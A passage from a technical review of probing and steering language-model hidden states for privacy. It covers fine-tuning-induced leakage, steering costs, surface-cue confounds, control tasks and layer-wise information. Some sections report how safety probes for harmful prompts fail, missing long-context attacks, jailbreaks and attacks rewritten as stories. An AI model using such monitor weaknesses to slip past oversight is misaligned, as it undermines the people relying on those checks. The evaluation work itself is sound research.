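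Leaking can also accompany a change in the hidden states. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that looks things up in emails and files without asking first. None of the examples contained a privacy violation, but accuracy on *PrivacyLens* fell by 70% on average relative to the original models. Training on the same tasks with an assistant that asks for permission left accuracy almost unchanged.

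Goel and colleagues read provisional answers from the hidden states at every layer of one of the models, Llama-3-8B, much as in the *PrivacyXray* experiments. The original model favoured the privacy-preserving answer only in late layers. The fine-tuned model never showed that preference, and its last layers favoured the leaky answer. Goel and colleagues also computed the difference of means between safe and leaky responses in each model. In the final layer, the two models' vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.75, while the equivalent vectors for common-sense questions stayed closely aligned. Fine-tuning therefore changed the privacy direction in that layer, rather than leaving it intact but unused. However, hidden states so close to the output mainly reflect the coming answer, so an earlier layer could still have contained the norm.

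### Steering and its cost

If the norm is present but too weak, strengthening it should reduce leaks. Wang and colleagues took the first principal component for each of the three parameters, scaled each to length 1, multiplied them by a strength α, and added all three to the hidden states at five layers. They compared this with adding a single direction from the logistic probe. They computed all the directions from their synthetic texts and applied them to their role-plays, ConfAIde, and PrivaCI-Bench. PrivaCI-Bench, a benchmark by Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), covers data practices prohibited by laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

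In the role-plays, steering Llama-3.1-8B with a single direction at α = 1 lowered leakage from 42.5% to 21.5%. For steering with the three directions, the paper reports two results, 5.0% in its main table and 0.5% in the text and appendix. The stated improvement of 98.8% matches 0.5%, or one leak in 200 answers, while 5.0% would be an improvement of 88.2%. The table shows leakage on the two benchmarks.

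| Benchmark and steering | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, none | 24.1% | 38.5% | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| ConfAIde, one direction, α = 0.5 | 47.4% | 39.6% | 68.5% | 58.5% |
| ConfAIde, one direction, α = 1 | 21.9% | 39.3% | 54.6% | 76.7% |
| ConfAIde, three directions, α = 0.5 | 2.6% | 33.0% | 5.2% | 27.4% |
| ConfAIde, three directions, α = 1 | 0.0% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 43.3% |
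| PrivaCI-Bench, none | 18.0% | 16.5% | 10.7% | 22.5% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, one direction, α = 1 | 64.7% | 13.3% | 30.7% | 73.3% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, three directions, α = 1 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% | 19.3% |

The three directions nearly eliminated leaks in Llama-3.1 and Mistral and helped less in Qwen. In Llama-2, they made leakage on ConfAIde considerably worse. The models' general performance greatly changes how to interpret these results. Wang and colleagues gave 200 instructions unrelated to privacy to the steered Llama-3.1, and GPT-4o-mini rated its answers from 1 to 5.

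| Steering | Helpfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 4.76 | 4.89 |
| One direction, α = 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| Three directions, α = 0.5 | 1.04 | 2.53 | 1.51 |
| One direction, α = 1 | 1.07 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| Three directions, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the strength that ended the leaks on both benchmarks, the model got the lowest possible score on all three scales. It could no longer write a sensible sentence, which could by itself explain why it stopped leaking secrets. Wang and colleagues consider the loss of quality manageable because a lower strength already reduces leakage on ConfAIde to 2.6%. But helpfulness at that strength was 1.04, and they didn't test any lower strengths.

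They also measured how many role-play answers were appropriate, so that garbled text wouldn't count as a success. For three directions at α = 1, 90% of the answers were judged appropriate. Half of the role-plays call for sharing the information, so at least 80 of those 100 answers must have been judged appropriate, even though the model got the minimum coherence score on other tasks. Either the steering does far less damage in role-play than on other tasks, or GPT-4o-mini accepted nonsense as an appropriate answer. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

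Part of the damage comes from the size of the change. Three perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √3, or about 1.73, so three directions at α = 0.5 shift a hidden state by about 0.87, not much less than one direction at α = 1. The two settings had almost the same effect on helpfulness. On ConfAIde, however, Llama-3.1 leaked in 2.6% of scenarios with three directions and 21.9% with one, so the direction of the shift seems to matter too. There is no control with three random directions of the same length. If those also stopped the leaks, the reduction would have little to do with privacy.

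Such a control matters even more because it isn't clear what the three directions represent. The texts that vary the recipient come from 100 different situations, so their first principal component may track the situation more than the recipient. The signs of the directions are also unclear. Wang and colleagues orient their main privacy direction so that appropriate flows score higher, but the labels on the single-parameter texts give only the parameter's value, such as who the recipient is, not whether the flow is appropriate.

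Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggest these details have a large effect. On ConfAIde at α = 0.5, each of the three directions alone raised Llama-3.1's leakage from 24.1% to between 53.3% and 62.6%, but all three together lowered it to 2.6%. They see this as evidence that the directions complement one another.

Their test of all five parameters of contextual integrity is harder to explain. In the three-parameter experiment, the direction for information type alone reduced leakage in the role-plays from 42.5% to 23.0%. When they generated new texts for all five parameters, the direction for information type alone increased leakage to 50.0%, at the same strength and on the same role-plays. They attribute the increase to noise from the additional directions for the sender and data subject, but this run added neither of them. The direction may have changed with the new texts, its sign may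 have flipped, or they may have applied it at different layers. Any of these would make the experiment weaker evidence for leaving out two of the parameters.

Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' steering experiment independently. The nearest later test is Chen and colleagues' location study, where steering was far less destructive. They predict the appropriate level of detail from the hidden state, then steer the reply towards less or more detail, or leave it alone if the middle level is appropriate. Averaged over four models, this raised the F1 score for matching the appropriate level from about 38% to 51%. Performance on general image questions fell by less than 3 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons and by 4.29 points in the other. When the researchers supplied the correct level from human labels instead of predicting it, the steered replies still matched it only 65%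 to 74% of the time, so predicting the level correctly would solve only part of the problem.

### Leaks in written reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and private details can appear there even when the final answer omits them. Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, tried to reduce these leaks by steering with a single direction, a few months before Wang and colleagues argued that one direction isn't enough. They ran three models on AirGapAgent-R, a set of scenarios in which an assistant holds personal information that is appropriate to share for some purposes but not others. They averaged the hidden states at the last input token separately for runs that leaked and runs that didn't, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction.

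They used 15% of the data to compute this difference of means, another 15% to choose the steering strength, and the remaining 70% for testing. The steering changes only the hidden state at the last layer and last input token. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reasoning leaked and how good the final answer was.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Answer quality before | Answer quality after |
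|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

The reductions are modest, but with 2,912 test cases they are too large to be sampling noise if the cases are independent. The steering also had small drawbacks compared with Wang and colleagues' steering. QwQ-32B still leaked in most cases, and the smallest model seldom produced a good answer with or without steering, so its low leakage is unimpressive. These results show that steering along one direction can reduce leaks somewhat, but not that it would do so in Wang and colleagues' scenarios, which use different tasks.

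Batra and colleagues' direction also has a different meaning, because they grouped the runs by whether the model went on to leak information. The direction therefore tracks an approaching leak, whatever its cause. Runs without a leak may include many where the requested information was fine to share, as well as runs where the model held back a secret, so the direction could partly reflect how sensitive the request was or which scenarios tend to produce leaks. Such a direction may be more useful for monitoring than a representation of the norm, but it is weaker evidence that the model recognises the norm.

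To locate this signal, Batra and colleagues counted the coordinates in each layer whose averages differed by at least about half a standard deviation between leaking and non-leaking runs. The counts peak at around layers 49 to 51 of 64 in QwQ-32B, 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 14 to 15 of 28 in the smallest model. These peaks come before the final 20% of layers, where they report that leakage is concentrated.

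## Surface cues and the controls that rule them out

A direction can separate private from harmless texts without tracking privacy. Private texts often contain digits, @ signs and people's names. In a particular dataset they may also be longer than the harmless texts, come from different templates, or deal more often with health and money. These surface cues accompany privacy in the data but don't make a text private. Like the stock phrases discussed earlier, they can give a direction a high score even on held-out texts.

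Suppose 95% of the private texts in a test set contain a digit and only 5% of the harmless ones do. A one-line program scores each text 1 if it has a digit and 0 if it doesn't. If we pair every private text with every harmless one, the private text scores higher in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs, and the two tie in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95, about what Zhang and colleagues report for the later layers of Vicuna-7B. Digits may predict privacy much less well in their texts than in this example, but the AUROC alone isn't enough to tell.

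In a test set of 500 private and 500 harmless texts, only 25 private texts would lack digits and only 25 harmless ones would have them. A digit detector and a privacy detector would agree on the other 950, so only these 50 texts can show which of the two a direction resembles.

### Four cells instead of two classes

The remedy is to write enough texts of the rare kinds. For digits, this gives four cells:

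| | Private | Not private |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | "Dana's number is 555 0142." | "Your order number is 555 0142." |
| No digits | "Dana lives above the bakery in Elm Lane." | "The bakery in Elm Lane opens at nine." |

The next table shows the average projection that each hypothesis predicts for each cell. The units are arbitrary, and the AUROC assumes cells of equal size and no noise.

| What the direction tracks | Digits, private | Digits, not private | No digits, private | No digits, not private | AUROC for privacy |
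|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Privacy only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, but digits more | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both, but privacy more | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only private details written in digits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The digit detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.5. But two different directions both score 0.75, and a direction that partly tracks digits can still get a perfect score, so researchers should report the four averages as well as the AUROC. The most useful comparison is between the order number and Dana's address, because the first two hypotheses predict opposite results for it.

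The same design works for inappropriate sharing. In the matched pairs by Wang and colleagues, the doctor's proper disclosure is formal (a consultation) and the improper one is casual (a dinner party). The design would add an improper formal disclosure, such as a letter telling Alex's employer about the depression, and a proper casual one, such as Alex's husband hearing about it over breakfast with Alex's consent. If the letter scores like the consultation and the breakfast conversation scores like the dinner party, the direction tracks formality.

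Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of cells, so balancing four cues against privacy requires 32 cells. Researchers can do this for the most likely cues, but they need other controls for cues they didn't think of.

### Baselines that read only the words

One easy control is to classify the texts without using the language model. A regular expression can detect digits or email addresses, and a word-count classifier can learn which words and short phrases are more common in private texts. If either does as well as the probe, the experiment gives no evidence that the language model contributed anything.

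Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this comparison for malicious prompts. (They are not the group behind the experiments on inappropriate sharing.) Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones, with nearly perfect accuracy on held-out texts. Wang, Wei and colleagues reproduced this with over 98% accuracy in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and phrases of up to three words. Its accuracy was mostly above 95%, ranging from 84% to 100% depending on the datasets.

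A strong baseline shows that the dataset is too easy to reveal whether the probe relies on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A weak baseline is also inconclusive, because the probe may use a cue that word counts miss, such as sentence structure. It therefore helps to score the probe separately on the texts that the baseline gets wrong. In the digit example, these are the 50 informative texts.

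Baselines can also use a simple measurement from inside the model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* measures how widely the last token spreads its attention over earlier tokens in the first layer. On a benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question, this measurement alone separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The probes did better, reaching at least 0.997, but much of the separation was available before the model had done much processing. On the three benchmarks without such a passage, the same kind of measurement never exceeded 0.774, even at the best of three layers.

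### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising items that recur in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by comparing a real task with a control task. For the real task, they trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

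A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network correctly predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on word identity.

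The items that recur in a privacy dataset are usually templates or names. A researcher could give each template a random label and split its texts between the training and test sets. If a probe predicts the random labels well, it can recognise templates, and a good score on the real labels may reflect the same ability.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching experiment, where researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5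 7B. Researchers could build a similar control for privacy probes by shuffling the privacy labels within each topic. Medical texts would still be labeled private more often than texts about the weather, so a control probe could still use the topic to predict the labels. The difference between the real probe's score and the control's would measure how much the real probe detects beyond the topic.

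*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This gap was the smallest in the comparison, which made the probe the least selective, although the paper's other experiments had pointed to the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels, since hidden states keep information about which word they came from, which is all the control task requires.

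For privacy, the more serious limit of random-label controls is that a probe that only detects digits passes them. It scores 0.95 on the real labels and about 0.5 on random labels unrelated to digits, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is a high 0.45. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), real probes reached at least 99.97% on a parity task, while control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. Even a result this clean rules out only memorisation, because a surface cue that reliably accompanies the real label would produce the same contrast.

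### Random directions and random weights

Private and harmless texts may differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent. To check this, researchers can compute directions for arbitrary concepts, such as cooking versus gardening, with the same estimator and the same rule for choosing the sign, and measure how well each one separates the privacy test set. They can then compare the privacy direction's score with the range of these scores instead of with the chance level of 0.5. In the earlier experiment on pleasant and unpleasant events, random directions reached about 60%.

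A digit direction would separate private from harmless texts better than nearly all of these arbitrary directions, so this control doesn't rule out a specific cue. To test for one, the researcher can compute a direction for the suspected cue, for example from harmless texts with and without digits. If this direction separates private from harmless texts about as well as the "privacy" direction does, the cue is enough to explain the separation.

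Researchers can test whether a probe's results depend on the model's training by probing a model with random weights, as Alain and Bengio did in an experiment on digit recognition. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and repeats the whole procedure. Untrained layers still mix information from earlier tokens into the last one, so they can preserve traces of digits and words.

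Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can also mislead, as Hewitt and Liang's results show. A linear probe identified 96.6% of the parts of speech from ELMo's trained second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network run on ELMo's word vectors. These similar scores don't show that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech, because selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words in the trained layer. Higher probe accuracy on the trained model doesn't establish much about privacy either, because training may simply have made the model better at carrying digits forward to the last token.

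### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are harmless texts that look like positives. For personal identifiers, they include order numbers, company helplines, the addresses of fictional characters, and sentences about privacy law that contain no personal information. Ordinary datasets have very few texts with digits but no private details, and hard negatives add them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful.

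Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), partly because they included hard negatives in the training data. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard negatives were harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and security experts collected and labelled them. The probe the researchers selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of the hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, flagged 0.3% and 14.09%, so a prompted model can also show a gap this large. The researchers deliberately accepted some false alarms on hard negatives by setting the threshold with a formula that gives false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as much weight.

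A hard negative rules out only the cues it contains. Order numbers can show that a direction responds merely to digits, but a direction that responds to digits next to a person's name would still pass, because order numbers seldom appear with names. "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" would test that direction better, because it contains both cues but no real person's address.

### When the data change

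The strictest controls hold out a whole template, language or type of identifier from the probe's training data. The choice of identifier type matters, because a probe that had only learned to detect digits would transfer perfectly from phone numbers to bank account numbers. Holding out a language tests whether the probe relies on English vocabulary, but the probe could still rely on digits and @ signs, which translation doesn't change.

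Wang, Wei and colleagues found that their probes were much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets. They trained one probe on Llama-3.1-70B with a set of forbidden questions and a set of ordinary instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out texts from the same sources but flagged only 0.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench, a dataset it wasn't trained on. It also flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in an unfamiliar set. A badly placed threshold can't explain this higher rate for harmless prompts if the probe's direction still ranked malicious prompts above them. A probe trained on different malicious texts in Llama-3.1-8B did better, flagging 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of the harmless prompts.

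Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, became one about bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts. After GPT-4o paraphrased the texts to change their structure as well, the probes flagged at most 17%. The researchers conclude that the probes mostly track the form of the instructions and certain trigger words.

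This experiment tests harmful texts with the typical structure, harmless texts with it, and harmless texts without it. It doesn't test harmful texts without that structure, which paraphrasing the harmful texts would provide. Without those paraphrases, the result also fits a probe that classifies any unfamiliar wording as harmless. The probe's collapse on other malicious datasets is also consistent with this explanation. Whether the probe relies on structure or on familiar wording, it would be a poor detector of harm.

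The probes' failure doesn't mean that the models can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly. Changing the layer didn't help the probes, which caught fewer than half of the AdvBench prompts at every tested depth. On familiar data, even first-layer probes had accuracies of 94% to 98%, which suggests that shallow cues were enough there.

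The Gemini probes failed for a different reason. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on very long ones that combined a malicious request with several code repositories. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The jailbreaks are the malicious prompts rewritten with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Jailbreaks |
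|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 3.33% |
| Selected probe (highest average over any 10 tokens) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% |

Averaging explains the linear probe's result. If a request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the other tokens still outweighed the request. The selected probe processes the hidden states with a small neural network and scores a prompt by its most suspicious stretch of ten tokens. It worked on long prompts without having seen any in training, so the hidden states did contain the necessary information, and averaging had obscured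 it. However, scoring by extremes can produce false positives. A linear probe that used the highest running average missed only 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts. A privacy probe that looks for one home address in a long email thread would face the same problems.

A probe can also generalise to one kind of change in its inputs and fail on another. The selected probe missed few of the known jailbreaks, but it missed 42.46% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

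Carefully matched training pairs don't guarantee that a direction will work on other data either. As described earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues inserted single bugs into correct programs and found a direction that separated new pairs made the same way but failed on a benchmark of independently written programs. Suspecting surface cues, they had a model rewrite the buggy programs, changing features such as variable names, and kept only the rewrites that still failed in the same way. Adding these to the training pairs made almost no difference, with both scores falling by less than two percentage points. The choice of layer was part of the problem, since selecting it on the benchmark's own programs raised the benchmark score from 19.6% to 32.9%. A direction from matched privacy pairs may likewise separate two versions of one story without detecting a breach of confidence in an ordinary email.

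The source of the training texts also mattered. On one benchmark, directions computed from the benchmark's own data succeeded 52% of the time on average, while directions from synthetic tasks succeeded 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On another benchmark the drop was much smaller, from 50% to 42%. These results are a reason for caution about privacy directions computed entirely from synthetic texts, though such directions may still work.

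A method can score well in many languages even if the directions it finds don't transfer between them. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, looked for directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts in 16 languages and several domains, including compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation. In two small Llama models, the F1 scores were above 0.9 for regulation, finance and law, and roughly 0.76 to 0.83 for social media. But they computed a new direction for each domain and language, because they held that what counts as safe differs between them. The results therefore show that the method works in many settings, but not whether one direction works in all of them. Testing that would require, for example, computing a direction from English texts and applying it unchanged to Thai ones.

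### Controls in the privacy studies

The table lists the main controls that the privacy studies describe, and the researchers may have run others. For personal identifiers, it includes no hard negatives such as order numbers, which would most directly test whether the probes are detecting digits rather than personal information.

| Study | Control | Rival explanation it addresses | What could still explain the score |
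|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Separate test texts | Memorised training texts | Digits, topic, or label words if the test texts included them |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering tested on social security and credit card numbers | A direction for only a few identifier types | The wording of the questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Matched pairs | Names, identifiers and topic | Formality and setting |
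| Wang and colleagues | Transfer to ConfAIde | Template wording | Cues that both datasets share |
| Frikha and colleagues | Separate test texts | Memorised training texts | The @ sign, or the type of document |
| Goodfire and Rakuten | Synthetic training messages, real test messages | Template wording | The format of the identifiers |
| He and colleagues | Held-out types of personal detail | Cues specific to one type | Confident recall of any fact |
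| Chen and colleagues (user attributes) | Probes without the added sentence, and a test with real users | The added sentence, and stereotyped role-play | Word clues such as "grandchildren" |
| Das and Fioretto | No prompt-profile pair in both training and test data | Memorised pairs | Recognition of the prompts |
| Chen and colleagues (location) | Separate test images, compared with always choosing the most common level | Memorised images and unequal class sizes | Visual features such as a private house |

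## Why separation usually grows with depth

A language model receives a text once, before its first layer, so no later layer can contain more information about the text than the input did. Probes for privacy and many other concepts still tend to do better in later layers, because a simple probe can use more of the information there. Attention may bring evidence to the token that researchers read, layers may combine separate words into meanings, unrelated variation may shrink relative to the concept, and the last token may come to reflect an answer that the prompt asks for. These explanations lead to different conclusions about privacy, and researchers can test most of them with fairly simple comparisons.

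### Why later layers can't contain more information

Suppose half of a set of texts are private. Before anyone looks at a text, the uncertainty about its label is 1 bit, as for the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between the hidden states and the label is the average reduction in this uncertainty for somebody who sees the hidden states and can do unlimited computation with them:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

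Here X stands for the hidden states, Y for the label, and H for uncertainty in bits. The data processing inequality states that no function t can increase mutual information:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

All the hidden states at one layer together determine those at the next, so layer 20 as a whole can't contain more information about privacy than layer 5 does.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves a stronger result for BERT, an older language model. If every sentence produces different hidden states, the sentence could in principle be recovered from them, so they contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. The paper concludes that looking for syntax in hidden states is "nonsensical" on this measure, because the answer is known before anyone trains a probe, and the same argument applies to privacy-sensitive content.

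The inequality applies to a layer as a whole. A single token position can gain information, because attention brings in content from other positions. This gain may not explain the rising curves in the many privacy experiments that read only the last token, because in theory that token could gain all of this information in the first layer.

The reason is a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that in almost any model of the usual type, different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token. The proof has three steps:

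1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a curve has no area.
2. They construct one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which leaves only the second possibility. Random initial weights then give the two prompts different states with probability 1.
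3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with none. The result therefore survives training.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. A developer could deliberately break its guarantee, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts for identical states and found none. They also found none when they rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits.

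The theorem covers the final layer, but the same argument should apply after any layer with attention. If so, the last token's state identifies the whole prompt from the first layer on, and mutual information can't explain why a probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 5.

Different states can still be very close, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a plane to separate private texts from harmless ones.

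### Usable information

Mutual information can be a poor measure of how useful information is, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show this with an example from encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other, but the plain text is far more useful to a person or an ordinary classifier.

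Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader to a set V, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best predictor in V assigns to the correct label. It measures the uncertainty that remains after that predictor has used X. Suppose half of the texts are private, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and the best linear probe always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8. The remaining uncertainty is 0.32 bits, so the usable information is 0.68 bits. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

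Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. The earlier example of doctors and accountants shows how a layer might do the same. In that example, two numbers, one for the information type and one for the recipient, together determine whether sharing is appropriate, so their mutual information with the label is 1 bit. The best a linear probe can do with these two numbers is give both labels a probability of 0.5, so its usable information is 0. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and writes the product on a third axis, a linear probe can read the label from that axis, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

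In practice, researchers can't find the best possible reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that they instead train a reader and estimate the remaining uncertainty on held-out data, so the estimate depends on the number of training texts. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes the amount of data in its measure of mutual information, which doesn't obey the data processing inequality either.

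Training set size matters when comparing curves from different studies. A larger set lets a probe detect fainter differences, which could raise the early part of a curve and make the later rise look smaller. Frikha and colleagues trained their email probes on more than 33,000 texts, while Wang and colleagues had 1,000 texts in their matched pairs.

### Attention brings evidence to the last token

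"Dana's number is 555 0142." and "Dana's favourite colour is blue." both end in a full stop. Llama models don't add position information to their token embeddings, so before the first layer the hidden state at the full stop is the same vector in both sentences, and so is its projection onto any direction. If every text in a dataset ends in a full stop, all comparisons between private and harmless texts are ties, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

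Averaging the embeddings over all tokens instead can separate the two sentences before the model does any processing. Suppose one coordinate of the embeddings is 1 for tokens made of digits and 0 for all others. The first sentence has three digit tokens out of eight, so its average on this coordinate is 0.375, while the second sentence's average is 0.

Attention in the first layer can give the full stop the same information. If it weights all eight tokens equally and copies this coordinate, the full stop's state gains 0.375. But in an email of 200 tokens with three digit tokens, equal weights would add only 0.015, which other differences between texts could easily hide. Training can increase the weight on digit tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so if digit tokens score 4 points higher than the others, each gets about 55 times as much weight, and the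 full stop gains 0.45.

Later layers can also pass information between tokens in stages. The last token of a phone number might first collect information from the digits before it, and the full stop might then attend to that token. A last-token probe can therefore improve over several layers even if the concept is only the presence of digits.

Researchers can test this explanation by scoring averaged states and last-token states from the same texts. If attention accounts for most of the rise, the averaged states should separate the texts from the early layers, and the last-token states should reach similar separation in later layers. Consistent with this, Frikha and colleagues' email probes, which used averaged states, were about as accurate after the first layer as after the last. But their study differs from the others in too many ways for a direct comparison.

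Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, suggest that attention also separates texts by subject. They collected scientific abstracts from six fields, recorded the last-token state at every layer of 11 models, and trained a linear classifier on each pair of fields. Accuracy increased towards the final layers, but in Mistral and Gemma it zigzagged on the way up. They attribute the zigzag to differences in attention. Gemma alternates between layers that attend to the whole text, which separated the fields well, and layers that attend only to nearby tokens, which separated them less well.

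Attention may well produce the clusters, but the zigzag isn't good evidence that it does. In Gemma 2, "nearby" means within 4,096 tokens, and Saglam and colleagues cut their texts off at 750, so every layer could attend to the whole abstract. For Mistral, they point to groups of attention heads sharing keys and values, but Llama 3.1 has the same design, and they mention the zigzag only for Mistral and Gemma.

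### Layers combine words into meanings

If a concept depends on how words fit together, collecting them in one place isn't enough to detect it. "Your order number is 555 0142" and "Dana's number is 555 0142" contain the same digit tokens with the same embeddings. A linear probe on averaged embeddings gives each token a fixed score and averages the scores. It can give "order" a negative score, but it can't change the digits' scores based on whether they belong to an order number. After a few layers, the hidden states at the digits can depend on the words before them, so a fixed direction can separate the two kinds of number.

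How much separation can grow with depth depends on the concept. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared BERT's hidden states with word embeddings that represent a word the same way in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT provided more information in only five of 11 languages, because most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur. For grammatical relations between words, it provided more in all 11, but by at most about 12%. By analogy, an email address should be detectable from averaged states within the first few layers, while detecting whether a disclosure is appropriate should take more layers.

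Separation by subject may also depend on more than individual words. When Saglam and colleagues masked the rarer words in their abstracts, most pairs of fields stayed separable in the last layers of two models until the masking reached fairly common words. But computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable after the lightest masking they tried, so the distinction between them depended on a few technical terms.

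In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured how much information a probe could extract from models' layers about a sentence's whole syntax tree, which depends heavily on how words relate. They argue that a probe should have the same form as the part of the model that might use the information, so they built one like an attention head. An average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the probe could extract up to 28.0 from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It extracted the most from the seventh layer of BERT and ALBERT and the ninth layer of RoBERTa. An untrained model with BERT's architecture didn't make the trees available in this way, so the middle layers' advantage comes from training.

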